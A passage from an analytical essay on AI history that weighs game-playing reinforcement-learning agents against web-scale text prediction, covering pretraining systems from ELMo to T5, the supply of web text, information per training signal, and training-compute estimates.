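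AlphaGo Zero supports the opposite view. Human games had helped AlphaGo, but they proved unnecessary and even inferior once search could supply better moves to imitate. If that were true in general, pretraining on human data would be a shortcut that an agent with enough resources could do without. The later evidence is mixed. StarCraft II has hidden information, long games and an enormous number of possible actions, so an agent that began by playing randomly would take very long to find a sensible strategy. DeepMind used human replays to get past that stage. OpenAI Five got past it in Dota, a comparable game, without replays, but its designers had built much of their own knowledge of the game into its reward. OpenAI's researchers had also used replays in 2017. Brockman says that he trained a network to copy how experts block their own side's minor units, a useful manoeuvre early in the game,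 and that a colleague then perfected it by reinforcement learning.

So by 2019 nobody had produced an expert agent in a complex video game of this kind without using some human knowledge. But this evidence came from only two games, and neither team had set out to test whether an agent could succeed without that knowledge. A supporter of agents could reasonably argue that using it saved months of training but didn't show that training without it was impossible.

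### Was it a reasonable bet?

The bet on game-playing agents was a very good forecast about games. Researchers had dismissed TD-Gammon as a special case and had thought a professional-level Go program was a decade away, and both times they underestimated what the methods could do. In six years the methods went from playing Pong to beating the Dota world champions, and each step used familiar ideas with more computing power. Someone in 2017 who expected them to master the next game too had a stronger case than someone who doubted it.

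Language, the obvious alternative, looked weak. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now". A more promising result had appeared by the podcast in November 2017, where Brockman described a network that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It had learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones as well as any system then could, while a slightly smaller network did not show the effect. Brockman said that they couldn't yet run anything larger than the first network. The result was intriguing, but it was limited to product reviews, and it would have been odd to give it the same weight as AlphaZero.

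The evidence was much weaker for the step from games to general AI. An equal opponent forces an agent to keep improving, but only in abilities that help it win the game they are playing. AlphaZero could play itself at chess for a century without learning to speak. Sutskever's children challenge each other in a world that already contains language, tools and adults. For self-play to produce general intelligence, someone would have to build a competition that only general intelligence could win. This may be possible, but no laboratory had such a simulation in 2017, and nobody could tell from results in Go how hard one would be to build. Berner and colleagues were more careful, expecting their method to work in any contest between two opposing teams that a laboratory can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies. That is a large class of problems, but it leaves out most of what people do at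 work.

Sutskever's forecasts went wrong in this way. He could judge how quickly an agent would master a given game, but he misjudged what that mastery would lead to. His predictions about Dota were off by only weeks. But on 12 July 2017 he also wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. The first three had not happened by July 2020, and the chatbot that convinced the public in 2022 came from a text predictor.

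The bet was therefore a sensible use of research money, but a poor basis for predicting when general AI would arrive. In 2017, a reasonable observer would have put agents' chances of reaching it first well above zero, without treating AlphaGo Zero as proof that they would. Able researchers expected agents to win, but they might have overlooked how strong text prediction already was, so their expectation doesn't show that agents could have won.

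## How many groups were already training models to predict text?

While DeepMind and OpenAI were teaching agents to play Go and Dota, researchers at several other organisations, and a few at OpenAI, were training networks to predict text. The arrival claim is stronger if there were many such groups and if each would have done the same work without the others.

### From guessing letters to reusing weights

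In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by asking people to guess a passage one letter at a time. He estimated that a letter carries roughly one bit for a reader who has seen the hundred letters before it. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits. Shannon's measure is the next-token loss with letters as tokens and logarithms to base 2, so researchers had the task and a way to score it long before machines could do it well.

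In a well-known 2003 paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a vector for each word and predict the next word from the few before it. From 2010, Tomas Mikolov used recurrent networks for the same task, mainly to improve speech recognition. Recurrent networks have no fixed limit on how far back they can draw information. In 2011, Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained one to predict text one character at a time. The text it generated was mostly real words in plausible grammar, but it made little sense. In 2017, six years after this work on text prediction, Sutskever told Musk that self-play was a key path to AGI.

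Most of this work aimed at better predictions, which help a speech recogniser choose between phrases that sound alike. In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained very large LSTMs on a standard collection of news sentences. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) gives the perplexity of the best single Google model as 30.0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the next-token loss, so a perplexity of 30 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 30 equally likely words.

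The other use of a text predictor is to provide starting weights for a network that will do a different task. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained a recurrent network on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage it had just read. They then used its weights to initialise a network that sorted texts into categories. Training a pretrained network further on examples of a particular task is now called fine-tuning. Ramachandran, Liu and Le (2016), in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, extended the idea to tasks such as translation. They trained a separate language model for each language and used their weights to initialise the two halves of the translation network.

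Predicting text was attractive because it uses unlabelled text, which is plentiful. Labelled examples are scarce, since a person has to write each label. Computer vision researchers already dealt with this problem by training a network once on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuning it for other tasks. Many language researchers knew this and wanted an equivalent.

### Seven systems in thirty months

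Between April 2017 and October 2019, four organisations or partnerships produced the seven systems below. GLUE, in the last column, combines nine tests of language understanding into one score out of 100.

| System | Institution and date | Training objective | Training data | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron | OpenAI, April 2017 | Predict the next byte | 82 million Amazon reviews | About 80 million weights | 91.8% on judging film-review sentences; previous best 90.2% |
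| ULMFiT | fast.ai and the Insight Centre, January 2018 | Predict the next word | 103 million words of Wikipedia | 3 LSTM layers of 1,150 units | 18–24% fewer errors on most of six classification datasets |
| ELMo | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington, February 2018 | Predict the next word and, reading backwards, the previous one | About 30 million sentences | 2 LSTM layers of 4,096 units in each direction | Best results on all six tasks tried |
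| GPT-1 | OpenAI, June 2018 | Predict the next token | Over 7,000 unpublished books | 117 million weights | Best results on 9 of 12 datasets; GLUE 72.8 |
| BERT | Google, October 2018 | Fill in hidden tokens; judge whether one sentence followed another | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | 110 and 340 million weights | Best results on 11 tasks; GLUE 80.5 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | Predict the next token | 40 GB of web pages | 1.5 billion weights | Best results on 7 of 8 text-prediction datasets, without training on them |
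| T5 | Google, October 2019 | Fill in missing spans of text | About 750 GB of web text | Up to 11 billion weights | Best results on many benchmarks after fine-tuning |

The sentiment neuron is the result that Brockman described on the Y Combinator podcast. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network for a month on four graphics chips. The network summarised each review it read in 4,096 numbers, and they fitted a simple classifier to these. A threshold on just one of the numbers classified 92.30 per cent of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096. When they fixed that number at a positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews.

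The network did less well on other material. On reviews of businesses it scored 95.22 per cent, slightly below a linear classifier that used only the most frequent short word sequences. Radford and colleagues partly blamed the training data, because product reviews contain little about hospitality or location. An obvious next step was to train on more varied text.

ELMo made pretraining easy to add to existing systems. For each word in a sentence, Peters and colleagues took the outputs of the pretrained network's layers, h₀, h₁ and h₂, and passed a weighted sum of them to whatever system was doing the task:

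ELMo = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Training on the task sets the weights s and the scale γ, while the pretrained network usually stays fixed. The vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Adding ELMo to one question-answering system raised its score from 81.1 to 85.8.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, adapted the language model itself to each task instead of building a separate system for each one. They thought earlier attempts had failed because researchers didn't know how to fine-tune such models without destroying what pretraining had taught them. Their method, ULMFiT, trains a model first on general text, then on unlabelled text of the kind the task uses, and finally on labelled examples. In the last stage, it makes the layers trainable one at a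 time. With 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews.

GPT-1 applied a similar recipe to a transformer and a wider range of tasks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues turned every task into a single string of tokens. For example, to test whether one sentence implies another, they joined the two with a marker and added one small output layer to the network. Without pretraining, the same network's average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

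For BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave up left-to-right prediction. When GPT-1 processes a word it can use only the words before it, which is a handicap when the whole sentence is available. BERT's training program selects 15 per cent of the tokens, hides most of them, and minimises

−Σ log p(xₜ | x̃)

where the sum runs over the selected positions and x̃ is the altered passage, including the words on both sides of each gap. They gave the smaller BERT the same size as GPT-1 to allow a comparison, and it averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks against GPT-1's 75.1. The comparison is not quite clean, since BERT also had about four times as many words to learn from and a second training objective.

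### Does pretraining pass the multiple-discovery test?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, an invention becomes more or less inevitable. In 1961 Robert Merton went further and argued that most scientific discoveries follow this pattern. He thought many appear to have only one author because rivals drop their own work when they see the result in print.

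Pretraining on text easily meets the requirement of several discoverers in a short time. Besides the groups in the table, Google researchers had the basic method in 2015. That same year, Ryan Kiros and colleagues published a network that learned from books by predicting the sentences before and after a given one. In 2017, Bryan McCann and colleagues obtained reusable word representations from a network trained to translate. These groups chose different objectives and used the results differently, which suggests they were responding to a common problem rather than all copying one solution.

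It is harder to establish that the groups worked independently. ELMo and ULMFiT are the strongest case. ELMo had a score on a public leaderboard by 17 November 2017, and ULMFiT appeared in January 2018, a month before the ELMo paper, so neither is likely to have grown out of the other. Howard and Ruder cite ELMo, but they probably added the citation in a later revision, so it doesn't show that ELMo influenced their original work. The two teams were separate but drew on the same literature. Both knew of Dai and Le's work, and Peters and colleagues adapted their network from Jozefowicz's at Google, halving its dimensions.

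BERT appeared four months after GPT-1 and was not an independent discovery. It cites GPT-1, ELMo and ULMFiT, presents its method as an improvement on them, and uses the same collection of books as GPT-1. OpenAI had relied just as much on Google's work. GPT-1 used a variant of the transformer that Peter Liu and colleagues had used to generate Wikipedia articles, and the paper names Dai and Le's work and ULMFiT as the closest to its own.

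Citations also miss some of the connections. The GPT-1 paper does not cite the sentiment-neuron paper, although Alec Radford and Sutskever worked on both. Jozefowicz worked on his 2016 model at Google, then moved to OpenAI and worked on the sentiment neuron. Dai and Le took their design, in which a model reproduces a passage, from earlier work by Sutskever, and his team at OpenAI then built on Dai and Le's work. The GPT-2 team thanked Noam Shazeer, a co-author of both the transformer paper and T5, and other Google staff for help with training infrastructure.

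On a strict reading of Ogburn and Thomas, then, there was one discovery with many contributors. But the arrival claim requires only that the work would have continued without any one laboratory, not that the contributors worked independently. Without OpenAI, the methods of Dai and Le, ELMo and ULMFiT would all still have existed by early 2018, and so would the transformer and Liu's version of it. Someone at Google could have combined them without seeing GPT-1. Perhaps BERT would have come a year later, but that delay wouldn't affect a claim about the early 2020s.

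Without Google, the field would have lost far more: Dai and Le's work, the transformer, the LSTM that ELMo adapted, BERT and T5. The idea of pretraining on text would probably have survived, since Kiros, McCann and the ImageNet example don't depend on Google's language models, but it is much harder to say how long the rest would have taken. Language models may have depended more on Google than on OpenAI, though some people call them an accident of OpenAI's history.

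### One generator for every task

All the systems before GPT-2 used text prediction mainly to prepare a network for other tasks. A developer still had to collect labelled examples of each task and train the network, or another system attached to it, on them. In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried to do without this task-specific training. They reasoned that a general system has to model p(output | input, task), and that plain language can specify the task as well as the input. Web text also contains examples of people doing tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation. To predict such pages well enough, a model must in effect learn to translate.

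OpenAI researchers tested GPT-2 on summarization and translation, though they hadn't trained it specifically for either task. To get a summary, they gave it a news article followed by "TL;DR", which internet users write before a short version of a long text. To get a translation, they gave it a few sentences paired with their translations, then a new sentence without one.

The results were mostly poor. GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. It scored 11.5 on a standard scale for translating French into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It answered 4.1 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50 per cent for systems that could look things up. Its best result was on questions about a given passage, where it matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000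 examples, but was far behind one based on BERT. Radford and colleagues called its performance without fine-tuning "far from use-able" in practice. They were interested in the trend, because the larger of their four models generally did better and even the largest had not yet learned all it could from the data.

Other groups had worked out parts of this approach. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) at the software company Salesforce trained one network to do ten tasks, each posed as a question in words. The network learned the tasks jointly from their datasets. Radford and colleagues doubted that anyone could assemble enough such datasets to produce a general system. They adopted McCann's idea of stating the task in language but looked for examples on the web.

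There was also something close to a true multiple discovery in June 2018, when two laboratories noticed that a text predictor can answer some questions without any training on them. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018), from Google, used language models to answer questions about ambiguous pronouns. For example, in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" could refer to the councilmen or the demonstrators. The method replaces the pronoun with each candidate and chooses the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. The GPT-1 paper, published the same month, also describes this method and does not cite Trinh and Le.

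But OpenAI's researchers at first treated the trick as a way to understand why pretraining helps, and Google's researchers applied it to one kind of test. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, a commentary on Radford's papers written with hindsight, describes a "gradual (and somewhat accidental) realization" that next-token prediction was good for more than learning representations. The papers support this interpretation. In 2017 Radford and colleagues said their analysis had focused on the network's representations, and they examined the text it generated only near the end.

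Of the seven systems, only GPT-2 was a single left-to-right generator that its makers presented as a way to do many tasks without fine-tuning. This step does much worse than pretraining on the multiple-discovery test. OpenAI's publication may have pre-empted its rivals, as Merton could argue, and nobody can rule this out. But accepting that argument makes the test almost impossible to fail, since any discovery with a single author may have had rivals who gave up. What a well-equipped group did after reading about GPT-2 is more useful evidence.

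### What BERT and T5 pointed to

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) had such a chance when they developed T5, which they described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They knew GPT-2 well, had more computing power than almost anyone, and wanted one format for every task. T5 would respond to "translate English to German: That is good." with "Das ist gut." But it learned to follow each prefix from labelled examples, and they wrote that they were concentrating on transfer learning, not on use without task-specific training.

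Their experiments gave them good reasons. They pretrained several small models on the same amount of text, with the same computation per example, and fine-tuned them all. A model with one stack of layers to read the input and another to write the output, pretrained to fill in missing spans, scored 83.28 on GLUE, while a left-to-right language model scored 73.78. On SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage, they scored 80.88 and 53.81. The two-stack model had twice as many weights, but a version that shared weights between the stacks, and so had no more than the language model, still scored 82.81 on GLUE.

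Much of this gap came from the way the left-to-right model read its input. When Raffel and colleagues let it use the whole input at once and predict only the output from left to right, its GLUE score rose to 79.68. Training it to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token added about two more points. So for a small model that would be fine-tuned, next-token prediction was somewhat worse than gap-filling for pretraining, and reading the input from left to right was much worse than using it all at once. The comparison didn't test how a very large model performs without fine-tuning.

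A sensible researcher in 2019 could easily have concluded that models that generate text from left to right were a dead end. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI said it was unclear whether more data and a larger model would be enough to overcome the inefficiency that BERT had exposed. The advantage they were looking for was also hard to see in a small model. The smallest GPT-2, which was the size of GPT-1, did no better on the factual questions than a program that gave the most common answer to each type of question. A laboratory that compared methods at that size and kept the best one would have had little reason to try a much larger generator.

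The form of the eventual systems therefore looks more contingent than their arrival. If "web-scale text predictor" includes a network that fills in missing text, then T5 is nearly enough by itself to show that one would have arrived without OpenAI, since Google built it before the end of 2019 with an objective inspired by BERT's. Raffel and colleagues cite GPT-2, but they could have taken the idea of a common format from McCann. If the phrase means a left-to-right generator that people can direct with ordinary instructions, the record up to 2019 contains one clear example and a strong rival with better scores. Others might have built such a generator within a year or two of OpenAI, or they might have stayed with fill-in models for much longer, depending on who was willing to pay for a large generator while its scores were still lower.

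The rival approach could also have become more general. T5 already wrote its answers as text and took the name of the task as part of its input. A laboratory could have kept adding tasks and instructions until the model could handle tasks it hadn't been trained on, and so arrived at something like an assistant without building GPT-3. Such a system would still have started by predicting human text, so it belongs with GPT-2 on the text-prediction route rather than with reinforcement-learning agents.

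## Did the supply of text decide the matter?

People wrote web pages to sell things, argue, share recipes and document software, and no AI laboratory had to pay them for it. A laboratory that wanted to train an agent needed someone to build an environment for the agent to act in. Radford and colleagues gave a similar reason for training GPT-2 on web pages instead of conversations, writing that the internet holds a vast amount of information that is "passively available without the need for interactive communication".

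This supply of text was available more than a decade before the field turned to language models. If it explained the turn, the turn should have come much sooner.

### A trillion words in 2006

*All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) announced that Google had processed about 1.02 trillion words from public web pages. Earlier n-gram models, which are built from counts of sequences of n words, had used a few billion words at most. Google released six DVDs listing how often sequences of up to five words appeared in the pages, but not the pages themselves. A year later, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than six times the 300 billion that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

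N-gram models couldn't do much with this text, because they predict the next word by looking up counts. In Google's sample, "initial" follows "serve as the" 5,331 times and "input" 1,323 times. A model that uses these counts makes "initial" about four times as likely as "input", even on a page about electronics. A model based on five-word sequences can use only the previous four words. More text improves the counts but doesn't remove this limit.

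By 2014 researchers outside Google had similar amounts of text. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, used an archive of web pages that anyone can download. Much of it was leftover text from automatic page generation, and the line "Add to" alone appeared 1.37 billion times. Removing duplicate lines eliminated about 80 per cent of the English text and left 975 billion tokens. They added samples of web text to a system that translated English into Spanish. On one test, 50 million lines raised its score by 0.5 points on a standard scale, and 1.3 billion lines, 26 times as much text, raised it by only 1.9.

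Google researchers were still enlarging n-gram models in 2017. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) reported that bigger ones trained on 230 billion words made better predictions. The field had the text, and some researchers already believed in using more of it. The field lacked a network that could learn more than short sequences from a trillion words, and affordable hardware to train one. The supply of text can help explain why the field turned to text at all, but not why it did so around 2019.

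### How much text was enough?

Radford and colleagues used far less text than Google had, but they chose it more carefully. They had tried Common Crawl and found many pages of poor quality, so they collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. They benefited from the unpaid work of readers as well as writers. After cleaning, the 45 million links yielded a dataset of slightly over 8 million documents, which they called WebText.

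For GPT-3, OpenAI returned to Common Crawl and kept the pages that most resembled collections it already trusted. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The filtered pages made up 60 per cent of the training mixture, a larger version of WebText 22 per cent, two collections of books 16 per cent and Wikipedia 3 per cent. Training used the Wikipedia text more than three times over, but used less than half of the Common Crawl text.

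In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text remains. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think only 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on, but that developers can partly make up for this by training on the same text several times. With both adjustments, Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

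| Date | Text | Approximate size in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Web pages behind Google's n-gram counts | 1 trillion |
| 2007 | Training text for Google's translation models | Up to 2 trillion |
| 2014 | English text from Common Crawl, without duplicate lines | 975 billion |
| 2019 | WebText, for GPT-2 | 10 billion (40 GB at four bytes per token) |
| 2020 | Collection for GPT-3 | 500 billion |
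| 2024 | Largest training sets in use | 10 trillion |
| 2024 | Effective stock of public text | 300 trillion |

Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the size of the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The *AI Index Report 2026* still mentions that range, according to Data Stewards. The shortage may limit future language models, but it came too late to affect the field's turn to them. By Epoch AI's estimate, a web one-hundredth the size would still have held ten times as much usable text as GPT-3 was trained on. Some of that text is in languages that were barely represented in GPT-3's training data, but the margin is wide. The turn to text depended on a large public web, but hardly at all on its exact size.

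### Counting bits

Text might also have won because a network can learn more from each example. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made a similar argument in a lecture at the NIPS conference in December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. If intelligence is a cake, he said, most of it is unsupervised learning, in which a system predicts some parts of its data from other parts. Supervised learning, from examples labelled by people, is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. A reward occasionally provides a few bits of feedback, while predicting the next frames of a video provides millions.

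LeCun was right about the proportions several years before most of the field, so the evidence of 2016 didn't lead everyone to expect agents to win. But his argument for prediction over reward applies equally to text and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice the indexed text. If quantity alone had decided the matter, the first broadly capable models might have been video predictors.

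We can redo LeCun's comparison for GPT-2 and OpenAI Five. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries up to log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6, bits. A game of Dota took OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps, and the final result, a win or a loss, carries at most one bit. 20,000 tokens of text could carry up to about 312,000 bits.

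Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, published a more general version in 2025. Suppose a network has to produce a single token, and gives the right one a probability of p. If the training program shows it the right token, it can learn

−log₂ p

bits. If it has to guess, and finds out only whether the guess was right, it can learn on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. An untrained network with GPT-2's vocabulary has a p of 1/50,257. It can learn 15.6 bits from seeing the answer but only about 0.0003 from guessing, because it already expects to be wrong. At a p of one half, it can learn one bit either way. At 0.9, guessing is better, with 0.47 bits against 0.15.

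Patel argues that this late advantage matters little. Each tenfold improvement in p takes roughly the same amount of computing, so a network that starts from nothing would spend nearly all its training where reward provides almost no information. His formula also explains why self-play succeeds. An equal opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half, so each game provides close to one bit. Sutskever was right in 2017 that equal opponents solve a real problem for agents, but a game still provides at most one bit if its result is the only feedback.

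### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 312,000 bits is much too high for real text, because some tokens are more common than others and the words before a token usually make it easier to guess. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token carries about 11 bits to a model that knows only how common each token is, and about 3 bits for most of training. At 3 bits each, 20,000 tokens carry about 60,000 bits.

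A network also can't store all the information in its training text. Ord checks his estimate against GPT-4 and, assuming a trillion weights and ten trillion training tokens, finds room for about 3 bits per token. But the answer depends heavily on the model. In his October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel does the same calculation for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets 0.07 bits per token. At that rate, 20,000 tokens leave at most 1,400 bits in the weights. That would still be about a thousand times what a bare win or loss provides, but far less than the original 312,000.

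The agents also had more than the final result to learn from. OpenAI Five, for example, received extra rewards during the game. Ord notes that a reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

The one-bit figure is wrong for AlphaGo Zero, because it also learned to predict the moves that its search preferred. With 361 points on the board and the option to pass, a single move can carry up to about 8.5 bits. A text predictor receives nearly the same kind of feedback, except that AlphaGo Zero's search supplies the answers. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) includes AlphaZero among the systems held back by a shortage of bits. That seems mistaken, since AlphaZero also learned from its search in this way. A shortage of bits better explains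 the limits of agents that had no search to learn from.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful the information is. In Ord's example, a network learns from the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which hardly anyone needs to know. Patel gives the prompt "Bob's favorite color is". No network could work out the next word, however intelligent, yet training adjusts the network towards whatever someone happened to write. A reward provides less information, but all of it concerns the task.

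The 2026 essay uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models, often producing large gains within a few hundred training steps. It says that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well, even though this gives feedback on every token. The essay reports this as general experience, without data, so it is weak evidence. The explanation is still plausible, because a few bits of relevant feedback can be enough for a model that is already close to doing the task, even though learning a language from scratch takes far more.

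Breadth may matter more than either kind of counting. To predict web text, a model has to learn about Ming dynasty politics as well as programming, because people write about both. Ord says that DeepMind hoped its Atari agents would carry skills from one game to another, but found that training on one game usually made another harder to learn. This supports the claim about order.

The calculation doesn't establish the necessity claim. It shows that prediction provides more feedback than reward, but an agent can make predictions too. The agent could try to predict what it will see next in its simulated world and check every prediction, without using any human data. Patel makes a similar point about people. An entrepreneur whose company fails learns very little from the failure itself compared with what she learned from everything she saw along the way. The calculation is therefore an argument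 against learning from reward alone, which is only one way to build an agent.

### Why not simulate everything?

A defender of agents can point out that a simulator, unlike the web, can produce unlimited training data. AlphaGo Zero could have played ten times as many games as it did, and its opponent improved along with it because it played against itself, whereas a web page stays the same however good the model gets.

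This works for board games because a short program can reproduce the game exactly. No such program exists for an accountant's work, where what happens next depends on what a client meant in an email, whether a colleague noticed a mistake, and what an auditor will accept. There may be no agreed score, or it may arrive a year later. To simulate the client, a developer would need a program that writes and answers emails the way clients do. Nobody had one in 2016, and building one would have meant solving much of the problem that the agent was meant to solve.

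Laboratories got game worlds, like web text, almost for free, because Atari, Blizzard and Valve had already built the games for players. But the web covers far more subjects than the games do. Even a modest sample of it contains a good deal of tax law, for example, which an agent could not learn from millions of hours of Dota.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on OpenAI's web-browsing agents, told Patel that he never saw how games would lead to general AI and that he wanted something more like an accountant. He now says the project was "way too early", because rewards were too rare for the agents to learn from. Developers train such agents today, but they start with a language model.

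Karpathy is explaining a failure in hindsight, and one failed project doesn't show that a larger one would also have failed. Still, Patel's formula predicts this failure, because p was close to zero for the first tasks. Work environments remain expensive even now that language models can supply the basic skills. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast site described an industry that earns billions of dollars a year making expert examples and training environments, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill.

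### If the web had been different

The supply of text resulted from earlier decisions, especially about copyright. In *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, Desai and Riedl (2024) explain that developers in the United States rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. They find the case for training on copyrighted text fairly sound in general, but much weaker when a company obtained books from illicit libraries.

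If publishers had stopped unlicensed book collections in 2015, OpenAI and Google would have had to find other text for GPT-1 and BERT. But GPT-2 trained on web pages, and books made up only about a sixth of GPT-3's training mixture. The models might have been somewhat worse at long passages, but the field probably would not have returned to reinforcement-learning agents.

A rule that also required a licence for each web page would have mattered much more. Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse, supplied OpenAI with only 3 billion tokens, a hundredth of what GPT-3 trained on. Laboratories would have had to buy text or look for it in government documents and old books. They might also have used scanned libraries, since American courts accepted the Google Books and HathiTrust projects as fair use. Desai and Riedl propose a repository in which researchers could train models on books without receiving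 copies, and a stricter law might have produced something similar sooner.

All this would have taken time and favoured rich companies. It might have delayed a model like GPT-3 by several years, or moved the work to a country with looser rules. A long enough delay would refute the arrival claim, but it would require more than a small change to history. Search engines also copy pages without asking, so a rule strict enough to stop the laboratories would have been hard to reconcile with web search.

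Putting most of the web's writing behind passwords would have changed who could build language models more than whether anyone could. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including the parts search engines can't reach, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens, six times as many as the indexed web, so most of the text is already out of public reach. If the rest had been too, Google and Facebook could still have trained on what their own users wrote, but OpenAI and the universities would have had neither Common Crawl nor the pages linked from Reddit.

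Desai and Riedl describe a shift in this direction. Site owners have added signals such as "do not train", and the *New York Times* has forbidden such use in its terms of service. These objections spread only after the models had become valuable, because site owners had little reason to forbid a use that nobody had yet found profitable. The web was therefore likely to stay open for about as long as developers needed it to train the first large models.

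Finally, laboratories could have invested heavily in simulated workplaces in 2016. More money would have bought more tasks, arranged from easy to hard so that an agent could succeed at some from the start. But nearly every office task involves reading, and an agent would need an enormous number of rewards to learn to read from reward alone. Its designers would have looked for a more efficient way to teach it. OpenAI's web agents already learned partly from recordings of people, and by 2018 anyone could have given such an agent the weights of a pretrained language model. This investment would probably have led laboratories to combine the two routes a few years earlier, with a text predictor inside the agent.

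## Did the economics of computing favour text prediction?

GPT-3 took an enormous amount of computation to train, but the largest reinforcement-learning agents had used a similar amount more than two years earlier. This suggests that greater computing power alone doesn't explain why text predictors overtook agents.

### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a text predictor with a simple formula:

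C = 6ND

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and C comes out in FLOP. The network does one multiplication and one addition per weight to process a token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, which adds four. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, this gives

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

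or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) start from 174.6 billion weights and get 3,640. They leave out the attention operation, which typically takes less than 10 per cent of the total. They also give figures for BERT and T5. For T5 they use 3 in place of 6, because only half its weights are active for any one token.

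No such formula covers agents. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700. A calculation for AlphaStar on the forum page *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* assumes that 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 boards of Google's chips, at a third of full speed.

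| System | Year | Kind | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's neural translation system | 2016 | Text | 79 | 6.9 × 10²¹ | Chips × time, with a guess about the data |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Agent | 1,700 | 1.5 × 10²³ | Ratio to AlexNet |
| BERT (larger version) | 2018 | Text | 6 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 6ND |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Text | 1 per pass through its data | 9 × 10¹⁹ per pass | 6ND |
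| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Agent | 770 | 6.7 × 10²² | Operations counted in software |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | Agent | 2,300 | 2.0 × 10²³ | Chips × time |
| T5 (largest version) | 2019 | Text | 382 | 3.3 × 10²² | 3ND |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Text | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6ND |

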